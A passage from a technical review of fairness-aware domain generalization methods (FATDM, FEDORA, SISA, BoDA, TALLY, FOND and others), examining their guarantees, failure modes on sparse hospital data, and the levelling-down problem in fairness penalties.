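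The main test of FATDM used scans labelled for an enlarged heart, with men and women as the groups and four age bands as the domains. FATDM was trained on three bands and tested on the fourth, where it had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the rival methods. A second test, on fluid in the lungs, used age bands as the groups and created domains by rotating the images by up to 60 degrees. All the scans came from one hospital in Boston, so neither test shows whether fairness would hold at a different hospital.

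### What the guarantee assumes about group 2

Theorem 4 in the same paper has a stronger conclusion but stricter conditions. It assumes that within each class and group the features have the same distribution at every source hospital, and that the new hospital is a mixture of the source hospitals. Under these conditions, the unfairness at the new hospital equals the unfairness at the sources. For example, if the features of group 2's ill patients have the same distribution at every source hospital, they have that distribution in any mixture too, so the model scores these patients the same way.

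Under the theorem, a model that is unfair at the source hospitals is just as unfair at the new one. A parallel guarantee for accuracy also requires every source hospital to have the same disease rate, so it does not apply to the three hospitals here, whose rates differ.

The theorem also requires the new domain to be a mixture of the training domains, which is a narrow condition. Suppose group 2's diseased tissue has a brightness of 80 at hospital A and 50 at hospital B. In a mixture of the two, some patients are near 80 and others near 50. If a new scanner shows this tissue at 65 in every patient, the result is not a mixture, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem covers changes in the proportions of patients from known scanners, but domain generalization usually aims to handle scanners that were absent from training.

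Gaps in the data weaken the promise further. Three hospitals form three pairs, and each pair needs a comparison for each of the four combinations of class and group, for a total of twelve. Four of these comparisons are impossible because hospital C has no group 2 patients. Another has too little data because hospital B has only five ill group 2 patients, compared with hospital A's 200. The other seven have enough data, but six of those compare group 1 patients.

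Suppose hospital D's patients are an equal mixture of the three source hospitals' patients. Ill group 2 patients make up 3.3% of hospital A's patients, 0.1% of hospital B's and none of hospital C's, so about 97% of the ill group 2 patients at hospital D would be like hospital A's. Even if hospital D drew 90% of its patients from B and only 10% from A, the figure would be 79%. Applying the theorem's guarantee to group 2 therefore amounts to assuming that new patients resemble hospital A's.

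A developer could work around the empty cells by comparing only the hospitals that have patients in a given cell, and might also leave out hospital B's five patients as too few. Group 2's ill patients would then all come from one hospital, so the penalty for that cell would always be zero, as in Kaai's comparison of error bounds. The model could rely entirely on the brightness that hospital A's scanner creates, and the training log would still show perfect invariance for that cell. Developers should therefore record how many patients from each hospital were used to compute each penalty, and treat a zero computed from only one hospital as missing.

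Keeping the five patients helps only a little. On average, a batch of 64 ill patients from group 2 would include one or two from hospital B. The translator would have to learn from five scans how the disease looks in group 2 on that hospital's scanner, and it could memorize those scans instead.

FATDM's translator could still produce a hospital C version of a group 2 scan, because it takes a scan and two hospital labels as input, but not the patient's group. But all its training scans from hospital C are from group 1, so its output may keep the contrast of hospital A's scanner, as might the output of the image generators in the previous section.

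### Training on synthetic domains

Another approach adds invented domains to the real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, proposed a method called FEDORA, whose published code has the name FDDG. It has three steps:

1. Train a network to split each image into three sets of numbers: its content, the signs of the person's group, and the style of the domain. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from all three.
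2. For each training image, keep the content, draw random numbers for the group and the style, and decode the result into a new image. The new image keeps the original label, and a small classifier assigns it a group.
3. Train the final model on the real images. Penalize it if its prediction changes between an image and the synthetic version, or if it treats the groups differently in either set of images. The weight of each penalty rises while the model exceeds a set limit.

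The method assumes that content and the signs of group membership look the same in every domain, and that only the style and the link between group and label may change. It also assumes that people with the same features and group are equally likely to have a positive label in every domain.

The scanner at hospital A breaks the first assumption because its contrast changes how the disease looks in group 2. The training loss doesn't determine where the network stores the resulting brightness. If the brightness ends up in the style or group numbers, the random draws will scramble it and the model will learn to ignore it. If it ends up in the content, the synthetic images will carry it to every invented hospital along with the label "ill", which strengthens the shortcut. A developer could check by decoding images of some of hospital A's ill group 2 patients in other styles and seeing whether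 the tissue stays bright.

The first penalty in step 3 discourages the model from changing its prediction when the group signs change. That makes sense if the disease looks the same in both groups, but not if the right prediction depends on the group, as with the shadow in the earlier example.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues mainly measure fairness by demographic parity, although their framework also allows equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is the better choice for the hospital data. At hospital B, 10% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 are ill, so a model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity.

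They also prove a bound on unfairness in the new domain, where $\rho$ is the difference between two groups in the share of people the model flags:

$$\rho_T\le\frac1N\sum_i\rho_{S_i}+\sqrt2\,\min_i d_{JS}\big(P_T^{XGY},P_{S_i}^{XGY}\big)+\sqrt2\,\max_{i,j}d_{JS}\big(P_{S_i}^{XGY},P_{S_j}^{XGY}\big).$$

This bound looks like Pham and colleagues', but it compares whole populations instead of each class and group separately. As printed, it fails for small groups. Suppose the source hospitals are identical, group 2 makes up 8.4% of patients at each, and the model flags nobody. Hospital D is the same except that its scanner changes group 2's scans so much that the model flags everyone in it. The gap at hospital D is 100 points. But the two populations differ in only 8.4% of patients, so the divergence is 0.084, the distance is 0.29 and the bound is $\sqrt2\times0.29\approx0.41$, or 41 points.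 A correct version would need a factor that grows as the group shrinks.

The error affects the theory, but the method may still work well. In one test, models judged whether people in FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs, were at least 50 years old. The domains were seven racial categories, left out one at a time, and the groups were men and women. FEDORA averaged 0.70 on a parity score where 1 means equal treatment, compared with 0.67 for FATDM and 0.51 for ERM. Average accuracy was almost the same for FEDORA (93.4%) and ERM (93.1%).

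FEDORA's parity score varied widely around its average. It was 0.94 when Black people were the unseen domain and 0.52 when White people were. The test removes a whole racial category from training but measures fairness between men and women, so it doesn't show whether the model treats the absent category worse than the others.

FEDORA was fairer than ERM on photographs divided by year and grouped by whether their location was in North America, with a parity score of 0.92 compared with 0.80. It was also more accurate, at 83.1% compared with 68.8%.

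*FEED* (2024) also separates content, style and group, and combines this with meta-learning, which usually simulates changes of domain during training. *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) aims to learn features that stay fair when both the images and the link between group and label change.

### When domains differ in the attributes that matter

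One hospital may need fairness by sex and another by race and age. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains* that with $n$ attributes, existing methods would need $2^n$ models to cover every possible set. Their method, SISA, uses a single model for all the sets.

SISA extracts two sets of features from each image. One set, which SISA makes invariant across all domains, helps the model diagnose accurately in new ones. The other set is for fairness and has a separate part for each attribute. The network that produces it takes as input the image and a list of the attributes that currently count as sensitive.

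During training, SISA translates an image into the style of another domain and gives the translated version its own list. For attribute $i$, let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the fairness features of the two versions. The penalty is

$$\begin{cases}\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert & \text{if both lists treat attribute } i \text{ in the same way},\\[2pt]\max(0,\ \epsilon-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

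The first line pulls the features together, and the second pushes them at least $\epsilon$ apart. A domain where race matters therefore doesn't have to share its race features with one where race doesn't matter.

This solves a different problem from missing records. In the published algorithm, the lists vary from image to image and the fairness penalty compares groups for each list, so the training images need labels for every attribute, and a hospital that never recorded race can't supply them.

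SISA also needs more filled cells than FATDM, because its translator works with images that share a label and the values of all sensitive attributes. A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, used four yes-or-no attributes (big nose, smiling, male and young). With two classes, that makes 32 cells in each of three domains, or 96 in total. Adding sex and two age bands to the hospital data would spread hospital B's five ill group 2 patients over four cells.

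Performance seems to fall as the number of attributes grows, though less for SISA. Palakkadavath and colleagues report that as they added attributes, FATDM's AUROC for detecting fluid in the lungs fell from 0.879 to 0.823, while SISA's fell from 0.877 to 0.867. Having fewer examples in each group would explain the fall, but the experiment didn't test that. Training on CelebA took 14.5 hours for SISA and almost 63 hours for FATDM's set of models. With only two attributes, FATDM's set trained faster in one of two tests.

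The fairness weight strongly affects these results. On CelebA, raising it from 1 to 5 reduced SISA's measured gap from 0.0017 to 0.0000, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.9% to 70.7%. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the less accurate model and might make both groups worse off.

### Removing information about the group within each hospital

Lian and colleagues base their method on *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. Their measure of unfairness, $\Delta$, is the average difference between groups in how the model treats people of the same class. With two classes and two groups, it is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it can't exceed 1. Their Theorem 2 is

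$$\Delta_T\le\frac{\sqrt{2I(G;\hat Y\mid Y,D)}+\sqrt{2I(D;\hat Y\mid Y,G)}}{|\mathcal Y||\mathcal G|\,\min_{y,g}p(y,g)}+\frac{2}{|\mathcal Y||\mathcal G|}\sum_{y,g}\delta_{TV}\big(P_T^{X\mid y,g},P^{X\mid y,g}\big).$$

The first information term measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group when the class and source domain $D$ are known. The second measures how much it reveals about the domain when the class and group are known. The last part, which training can't change, is the total variation distance $\delta_{TV}$ between scans at the new hospital and those in the pooled training data.

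The denominator contains $p(y,g)$, the share of the rarest combination of class and group. The proof confirms that the square roots cover only the numerator, so halving that share doubles the fraction. In the hospital data the rarest combination is group 2's positives, with 205 of 13,100 patients, and the denominator is

$$2\times2\times\frac{205}{13{,}100}\approx0.063.$$

If the four combinations were equally common, the denominator would be 1. For the same amount of information, the fraction is 16 times as large because group 2's positives are rare.

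The bound is therefore very loose here. Suppose a model detects 90% of group 1's ill patients and 60% of group 2's at every hospital, with equal false positive rates. The true $\Delta$ is $(0.30+0)/2=0.15$. The first information term is about 0.0037 in natural-logarithm units, which gives a bound of at least 1.4, more than the largest possible value of $\Delta$. For the bound to reach 0.1, that term would have to be below 0.00002. Even if the model were perfectly fair, chance variation among 13,100 patients would produce an estimate several times larger than that.

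The bound can also fail outright when groups never share a hospital. Lian and colleagues assume that every domain has the same groups. Suppose that hospital A treated only group 2, hospitals B and C treated only group 1, and the model flagged everyone at hospital A and nobody elsewhere. Both information terms would be zero, because everyone within a hospital belongs to the same group, so the group adds no information, and everyone within a group gets the same prediction, so the predictions give no information about the hospital. If hospital D's patients looked like the training patients, the last part would be zero too, and the bound would rule out any gap even though the model would flag all of group 2 and none of group 1.

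For training, Lian and colleagues show that the second information term can't exceed the sum of two others:

$$I(D;\hat Y\mid Y,G)\le I(D;\hat Y\mid Y)+I(G;\hat Y\mid Y,D).$$

They reduce the two on the right, which require different comparisons from FATDM's. The first compares hospitals within each class without separating the groups, and the second compares groups within each class at the same hospital. Neither requires patients from group 2 at a second hospital. Hospital A alone has 200 ill patients from group 2 and 1,000 from group 1, which is enough for the second comparison.

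This may help against hospital A's scanner shortcut. Among ill patients there, only group 2's diseased tissue looks unusually bright, so brightness reveals the group. A penalty on features that reveal the group would push the model away from brightness and towards texture, without needing any patients from hospital C. But the same penalty would also discourage the model from using a real sign of disease that appears only in group 2, because the method can't distinguish such a sign from a scanner artefact using hospital A's data alone.

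Mutual information is hard to calculate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so the method uses *distance correlation* instead. This measure compares how far apart each pair of patients is in two representations. It is high when patients who are far apart in one tend to be far apart in the other, and zero when the representations are independent.

Training has two stages. The first trains one network to recognize the domain and another to recognize the group, then freezes both. The second trains the diagnostic model to minimize

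$$(1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{dCor}(Z_G,Z\mid Y,D)+\gamma\,\mathrm{dCor}(Z_D,Z\mid Y),$$

where $Z$ stands for the diagnostic model's features, and $Z_G$ and $Z_D$ are the features from the group and domain networks. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to fairness and less to accuracy.

This loss leaves out the constant denominator, so the method does not account for how rare a group is. Suppose a model flagged all 200 of hospital A's ill group 2 patients and none of hospital B's five. The second information term in the theorem would be only 0.0018 before the division and 0.96 after it. Training on the undivided quantities therefore gives the failure at hospital B very little weight, far less than the bound does.

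### How the methods compare in new domains

Lian and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, AffectNet (photographs labelled by facial expression) and Jigsaw (online comments). The table gives the CelebA results, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Four domain-generalization methods | 86.9 to 88.6 | 13.2 to 14.5 | 14.6 to 17.2 |
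| Four fairness methods | 69.5 to 82.4 | 8.2 to 10.4 | 12.5 to 14.1 |
| FEDORA | 85.7 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| FATDM | 85.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Lian and colleagues, domain penalty only | 89.6 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Lian and colleagues, fairness penalty only | 79.4 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Lian and colleagues, both penalties | 88.7 | 3.1 | 8.2 |

The four methods designed only for domain generalization made the model more accurate, but their equal opportunity gap was wider than ERM's in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three datasets. Developers who adopt such a method for its accuracy should therefore expect to check its fairness separately.

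The two penalties also worked much better together than apart. On CelebA, the fairness penalty alone reduced the equal opportunity gap by only 0.1 points, and the domain penalty alone widened it by a point. Using both reduced it by 7.4 points. This fits the idea that fairness learned in the source domains doesn't carry over unless the features also carry over. On AffectNet, the fairness penalty alone had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 10.1 to 8.4 points, and both together reduced it to 4.3.

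These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For each method with an adjustable trade-off, the researchers reported the setting whose results in the test domain came closest to the best accuracy and the smallest gap, but a developer choosing a setting would have no results from hospital D. This matters less for comparing methods whose settings were chosen this way than for predicting how well any of them would do in practice.

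The size of the full method's lead also depends on the test domain. The main AffectNet test used people aged 30 and over for training and children under 10 for testing, with perceived race as the protected attribute. The full method's equal opportunity gap was 4.3 points, compared with 5.9 for FEDORA and 6.3 for FATDM. With people aged 70 and over as the test domain, the gaps were 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9 points respectively, and varied by about half a point between training runs.

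Dividing the same AffectNet training images into more age bands seemed to reduce the gap, from 5.2 points with two source domains to 4.3 with three and 3.9 with five. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak. Narrower age bands also leave fewer people from each group in each domain, so dividing the images further could hurt when a group is already scarce.

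### What each method requires

Li and Zhang (2024) state explicitly in *FAIRM* that their guarantees of fairness and generalization depend on a condition about the diversity of the training environments. They developed algorithms for linear models and tested the approach on synthetic data and handwritten digits, which are simpler settings than using a neural network to read scans.

None of the main experiments on FATDM, FEDORA, SISA or Lian and colleagues' method removed a group from some source domains while keeping it in others. The methods' success on fuller data is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they handle a domain-linked group.

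Researchers could use AffectNet to run a version of the experiment proposed earlier for hospitals with fairly little effort. They could train each method twice on the same number of Black faces, once with those faces spread across all three source age bands and once with all of them in a single band, and compare the error rates for Black children.

For the three hospitals, Lian and colleagues' method is the most promising of the four if the disease looks alike in both groups, because it can use the large group 2 sample at hospital A. If the disease looks different in group 2, the method could erase signs the model needs. FATDM would preserve those signs in principle, but it needs more than five ill group 2 patients from outside hospital A to identify which signs are reliable.

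| Method | Group labels in training | Cells it needs | Same attributes everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATDM | Yes | Each class and group in at least two domains, and in all of them for the full guarantee | Yes |
| FEDORA | Yes | Each class and group in at least one domain, if its appearance doesn't depend on the domain | Yes |
| SISA | Yes, for every attribute | Each class and combination of attributes in at least two domains | No, the attributes that count as sensitive can differ |
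| Lian and colleagues | Yes | Each class in at least two domains, and the groups together in the same domain for each class | Yes |

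## Training methods for classes seen in only one domain

When a disease appears at only one hospital, a training method must use other classes to learn how hospitals differ. BoDA was designed for classes that are unevenly spread across domains or missing from some, and FOND specifically for domain-linked classes, which appear in only one domain. Both were tested on pictures of objects and animals, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

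### How mismatched classes split the features

In *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022) first trained ordinary ERM networks to recognize digits from two sources, handwritten numerals on coloured backgrounds and house numbers in photographs. They varied only the mix of digits in the training data and kept the test images the same.

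Accuracy was 90.5% when every digit was equally common in both sources. When the same digits were rare in both sources, the network still gave similar features to images of the same digit from either source. When the digits that were common in one source were rare in the other, the features split into two clusters, one for each source, and accuracy was lowest. In that case, an image's source is a strong clue to which digit it shows, so the network can reduce its training loss just by telling the sources apart.

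This mismatch is most extreme for a domain-linked class, which appears in only one training domain. The experiment did not include such a class, since every digit had at least ten training images from each source.

To describe such splits, the researchers measure how far the features of one domain-class pair lie from the average features of another. If $\mu_{d',c'}$ is the average for class $c'$ in domain $d'$, the distance from pair $(d,c)$ is

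$$\mathbb{E}_{z\in(d,c)}\,\lVert z-\mu_{d',c'}\rVert .$$

They then compute three averages of these distances: $\alpha$ for the same class in different domains, $\beta$ for different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ for different classes in different domains. Good features have low $\alpha$ and high $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For each mix of digits, they trained 20 ERM networks with different settings, and $(\beta+\gamma)-\alpha$ closely tracked test accuracy.

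A developer could compute these averages for a medical model, but they would exclude any domain-linked class. Such a class has no second domain to measure a distance to, so a low $\alpha$ would describe only the other classes.

### What BoDA does with a missing class

BoDA, short for Balanced Domain-Class Distribution Alignment, adds a loss based on these distances to the usual classification loss. For an image $i$ of class $c_i$ from domain $d_i$, with features $z_i$, the added loss is

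$$-\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{d\ne d_i}\log\frac{\exp\!\big(-w_{d,c_i}\lVert z_i-\mu_{d,c_i}\rVert\big)}{\sum_{(d',c')\ne(d_i,c_i)}\exp\!\big(-w_{d',c'}\lVert z_i-\mu_{d',c'}\rVert\big)},\qquad w_{d',c'}=\frac{1}{N_i}\Big(\frac{N_{d',c'}}{N_i}\Big)^{\nu}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of domains, $N_i$ is the number of training images in the image's own domain-class pair, $N_{d',c'}$ is the number in the other pair, and $\nu$ is 1 by default. The numerator pulls the image towards the average of its own class in other domains, and the denominator pushes it away from other classes. The factor $1/N_i$ stops large pairs from dominating. The second factor makes small pairs move towards large ones more than large ones move towards small ones, because an average over a few images is unreliable.

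Suppose a developer applies this to the three hospitals and treats each combination of group and disease status as a class. The weight on hospital A's average is $(1/5)(200/5)=8$ for each of hospital B's five ill group 2 patients. The weight on hospital B's average is $(1/200)(5/200)=0.000125$ for each of hospital A's 200. Training therefore pushes the five to resemble the 200, with almost no push in the other direction. This could help against the scanner shortcut, because no images at hospital B look unusually bright, so the two sets of patients can match on texture but not on brightness. However, the network could also memorize the five patients.

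When a domain-class pair has no training examples, $N_{d',c'}$ is zero and so is the weight. The exponential then equals 1 regardless of the features, so the pull disappears. A domain-linked class has empty pairs in every other domain, so only the push away from other classes remains. BoDA can separate such a class from the others, but any benefit in a new domain can come only indirectly, from features the network learned on classes that appear in several domains.

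### Results on pairs with no training images

Yang, Wang and Katabi tested BoDA on every domain-class pair in five image collections, including pairs that had no training images. PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had training images for every pair. The table gives accuracy on the other four.

| Collection | ERM, pairs with many images | ERM, empty pairs | Best BoDA variant, empty pairs | Guessing |
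|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 84.6% | 32.9% | 43.3% | 20% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 87.8% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 1.5% |
| TerraInc (wild animals) | 85.6% | 14.4% | 21.7% | 10% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 66.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% | 0.3% |

This matches the case of group 2 at hospital C, where the model has seen both the hospital and the group but never together. Unlike hospital D, every domain tested here was in the training data. BoDA improved accuracy on pairs with no training examples in all four collections, but accuracy stayed far below the level for pairs with many training examples.

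Some of that shortfall may have other causes, because the empty pairs involve different classes from the full ones. An animal that rarely passes a camera may also be hard to recognize when it does.

The test sets are small too, with at most 30 images per pair in VLCS and 20 in TerraInc. In OfficeHome, every published accuracy on empty pairs is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 20 test images scored in each of three training runs. The improvement from 63.3% to 66.7% would then be two more correct answers out of 60.

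The best BoDA variant also retrains the final classifier on class-balanced data after freezing the features. Retraining without BoDA's loss raised average accuracy on TerraInc from 75.3% to 81.6%, most of the way to BoDA's 83.0%. But it left accuracy on the empty pairs at 12.9%, slightly below ERM, so BoDA's gain on those pairs probably comes from aligning the features.

In new domains, BoDA averaged 65.5% across the five collections, compared with 63.3% for ERM. The largest gain was on TerraInc, where the mix of classes differs most between domains. These averages cover all classes, including those present in every source domain.

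### Giving an image another domain's style

TALLY, a later method, tries to supply what BoDA's loss leaves out. Yang, Yao and colleagues take the features $s_i$ of one image and give them the style of another image $j$:

$$\tilde s=\sigma(s_j)\,\frac{s_i-\mu(s_i)}{\sigma(s_i)}+\mu(s_j).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of an image's features across its area. The new features keep the label of image $i$. TALLY samples $i$ with every class equally likely and $j$ with every domain equally likely. As a result, a class seen only in paintings also appears in training with the style of photographs and sketches.

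The researchers removed images from four collections to make the class sizes more uneven, then tested the methods in new domains. ERM averaged 57.3%, BoDA 59.4% and TALLY 61.1%. On camera-trap photographs from new locations, macro-F1 was 32.0% for ERM, 32.9% for BoDA and 34.4% for TALLY. The differences are consistent but modest, and the scores again combine all classes.

TALLY assumes that a domain's style affects every class in the same way. Hospital A's scanner violates that assumption because it brightens diseased tissue only in group 2. Restyling a scan changes its overall brightness and contrast, but the diseased tissue would still stand out from the tissue around it, and the model would learn to treat that as a sign of the disease at every hospital.

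TALLY also blends each image with an average for its class. Averaging across domains is meant to cancel out their styles, but a domain-linked class appears in only one domain, so its average keeps that domain's style.

### How FOND works

FOND, the method that Kaai and colleagues proposed, minimizes three terms:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{c}L_{\text{con}}+\lambda\,\big|L_{\text{linked}}-L_{\text{shared}}\big| .$$

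The training loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second is a *contrastive loss*, which compares images in pairs and trains the model to give them similar features if they belong to the same class and different features otherwise. The third penalizes any difference between the average classification loss on domain-linked classes (those seen in only one training domain) and that on domain-shared classes (those seen in several).

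For image $i$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{a_{ip}\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}b_{ik}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other images of the same class in the training batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The weight $a_{ip}$ can exceed 1 when the two images come from different domains. The weight $b_{ik}$ can exceed 1 when they show different classes in the same domain. A larger $b$ makes the network work harder at separating, say, a photograph of a dog from a photograph of a horse, where style is no help.

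The weight $a$ has no effect on training in the formula as printed, because $\log(ax) = \log a + \log x$ and $\log a$ doesn't depend on the features. If the code follows the formula, a version of FOND with only $a$ switched on should train the same way as a version with neither weight. The difference between their published accuracies on one test, 44.0% and 51.3%, would then be due only to chance and would give some idea of how noisy these experiments are.

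Contrastive methods need images of a class from several domains to learn what stays the same across them. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) explicitly bases its method on links between images of the same class in different domains. A domain-linked class has no such links because all its images come from one domain. FOND learns from the links in the domain-shared classes, and the penalty is meant to push the network towards features that also serve the domain-linked classes.

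The researchers compared losses to compute the penalty because they couldn't use an ordinary fairness measure. Demographic parity, for example, would require the model to predict "giraffe" equally often whether or not the picture shows a class from the giraffe's own set.

### Results with many and few shared classes

The experiments used VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, each with three training domains and one test domain. Domain-linked classes appeared in one training domain, and domain-shared classes appeared in two. Domain-shared classes made up about two thirds or more of the classes in one setting and about 40% in the other. The table gives test-domain accuracy on the domain-linked classes, as reported in Kaai's thesis.

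| Setting | Collection | Domain-linked classes | ERM | FOND without the penalty | FOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared | VLCS | 1 of 5 | 51.8% | 51.7% | 72.1% |
| | PACS | 2 of 7 | 14.7% | 17.5% | 19.1% |
| | OfficeHome | 15 of 65 | 37.5% | 40.8% | 40.6% |
| | Average | | 34.6% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Few shared | VLCS | 3 of 5 | 50.7% | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| | PACS | 4 of 7 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
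| | OfficeHome | 40 of 65 | 38.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| | Average | | 41.9% | 41.5% | 41.2% |

FOND beats ERM by 9.3 points on average when domains share many classes, but does slightly worse than ERM when they share few. Kaai lists this weakness among the method's limits. It makes sense, because FOND has to learn from the shared classes.

The two settings can't be compared directly because they have different domain-linked classes. ERM's fall on PACS from 36.5% to 14.7% reflects the two classes that were left, on which ERM did about as well as guessing among seven classes (14.3%), so it doesn't show that sharing more classes did harm. When Kaai followed only the classes that were domain-linked in both settings, FOND's accuracy on them rose in VLCS and PACS as more of the other classes became shared. In OfficeHome it fell, perhaps because training concentrated on the 25 classes that had gained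 a second domain.

The class lists are also not entirely reliable. In the setting with few shared classes, the 2023 paper lists five domain-linked classes for PACS, but its own count implies four. In the other setting, it lists 26 for OfficeHome, but its count implies 15.

### One class behind the headline

Nearly three quarters of FOND's 9.3-point gain over ERM comes from VLCS, and without that dataset the gain would be less than 4 points. On PACS and OfficeHome, FOND beats the best competing method for each dataset by only about one point.

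The VLCS result covers only one domain-linked class, apparently cars, so repeating the experiment with other random seeds can't show whether the gain would hold for birds or chairs. The entire gain comes from the penalty, since FOND without the penalty did no better than ERM.

Accuracy on one class is also easy to raise. Accuracy on cars, for example, is the share of car pictures that the model labels "car", so a model that called everything a car would score 100%. A model that chose "car" whenever it was unsure would score higher on cars and lower on the other classes. Kaai and colleagues acknowledge that FOND's strong result on VLCS came with lower accuracy on the shared classes. They show this trade-off in a plot but don't tabulate it, and readers would need the false positive rate for cars to tell whether the model recognizes cars better or just labels more pictures "car".

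How the researchers chose settings probably inflates the figures too. For each method, they tried five random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on domain-linked classes in the held-out domains, the same domains whose results they report. They used source data to decide which version to save within each training run, but they chose the settings using the test domains.

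Every method had the same advantage, but it helps methods more when their results vary more across settings. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy across settings had a standard deviation of 3 points for one method and 10 for another, choosing the best of five would add about 3.5 points to the first and 11.6 to the second. Some settings may really be better, but a developer with no data from the new domain couldn't identify them this way.

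I would therefore treat FOND as a promising idea with one striking result.

 

### When the penalty rewards a worse model

FOND's penalty can also reward levelling down. Let $s$ be the share of the task loss that comes from domain-shared classes, so that

$$L_{\text{task}}=s\,L_{\text{shared}}+(1-s)\,L_{\text{linked}} .$$

While the domain-linked classes have the higher loss, the penalty is $\lambda(L_{\text{linked}}-L_{\text{shared}})$. Leaving the contrastive term aside, the objective becomes

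$$(s-\lambda)\,L_{\text{shared}}+(1-s+\lambda)\,L_{\text{linked}} .$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $s$, the coefficient of $L_{\text{shared}}$ is negative, so the objective falls when the model gets worse at the shared classes. For example, with $s=0.8$ and $\lambda=1$, the objective is $-0.2\,L_{\text{shared}}+1.2\,L_{\text{linked}}$.

| | Shared-class loss | Domain-linked loss | Task loss | Objective, $\lambda=1$ | Objective, $\lambda=0.5$ |
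|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Shared classes get worse | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Domain-linked classes improve | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The model in the second row counts as an improvement when the weight is 1, even though its task loss has nearly doubled and no class has benefited. It counts as worse when the weight is 0.5.

Reducing the domain-linked loss by 0.1 still lowers the objective by 0.12, while raising the shared loss by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.02. If the network can fit all the training images, both losses can reach zero, and raising the shared loss gives no advantage in the end. The risk of levelling down is greatest when the domain-linked loss can't fall any further, for example because some of the images are ambiguous. The objective is then lowest when the shared loss is equally high.

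The penalty can also hurt the classes it is meant to help. A model may easily fit a class from a single domain in training by using a shortcut, and the loss on that class may then be lower than the loss on the shared classes. In that case, if $\lambda$ exceeds $1-s$, which is only 0.2 in this example, raising the domain-linked loss lowers the objective.

Below both thresholds, the penalty only reweights the class losses. With $s=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, when the domain-linked loss is higher, the shared classes get a weight of 0.7 and the domain-linked classes get 0.3. The thesis refers readers to the published code for the range of weights it searched, so the derivation establishes a risk but doesn't explain the VLCS results.

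### The debate over levelling down

Other fairness methods have the same weakness. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that existing methods often narrowed gaps between groups in image classifiers by worsening performance for every group, especially the best-served one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to defining fairness as a small gap. They propose instead requiring a minimum acceptable rate for each group, which a model can meet only by serving the worse-off group well enough.

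Philosophers had debated this long before. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit (1995) set out the objection that if inequality is bad in itself, harming the better-off must be an improvement in one way, even when it helps nobody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin (2000) replied that this is acceptable because a change can be better in one respect but worse overall.

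A training objective adds everything up into one number, so Temkin's reply works for it only if the weights are set suitably. When $\lambda$ is below $s$, levelling down reduces the penalty but makes the total worse, as Temkin would want. When $\lambda$ is above $s$, levelling down improves the total as well.

A different defence applies to competitive goods such as jobs, where reducing one group's advantage can improve the other's chances. It doesn't apply to diagnosis, because missing the disease in a group 1 patient doesn't help anyone in group 2.

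### If the penalty compared groups of people

FOND would have nothing to penalize in the hospital example, because ill and healthy patients both appear at all three hospitals. The developer would have to compare the losses of the two patient groups instead. This is in one way easier than comparing classes, because each group includes both ill and healthy people, which lets the developer use equal opportunity or equalized odds.

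Levelling down lowers the total training loss when $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold that depends on which patients the penalty compares. If the penalty compares all of group 1 with all of group 2, group 1's share of the task loss is $12{,}000/13{,}100$, so the threshold is 0.92. If it compares only ill patients, as equal opportunity does, the relevant share is $1{,}700/13{,}100$, so the threshold is 0.13.

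Suppose the model misses 170 of group 1's 1,700 ill patients (10%) and 41 of group 2's 205 (20%), and makes no other mistakes. If the loss counts mistakes and $\lambda$ is 1, the objective is $211/13{,}100+0.10\approx0.116$. Missing another 170 patients in group 1 would close the gap in miss rates and lower the objective to 0.029. Halving group 2's misses would also close the gap and lower the objective to about 0.015. The second outcome is better under this objective, but only slightly, and the first may be much easier for a network to reach.

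A one-sided penalty avoids this. The developer could set a limit $m$ on group 2's loss and minimize

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\max(0,\,L_{\text{group 2}}-m).$$

Raising group 1's loss can then only worsen the objective. This is similar to setting a minimum true positive rate for each group, although limiting the training loss doesn't guarantee that rate at a new hospital.

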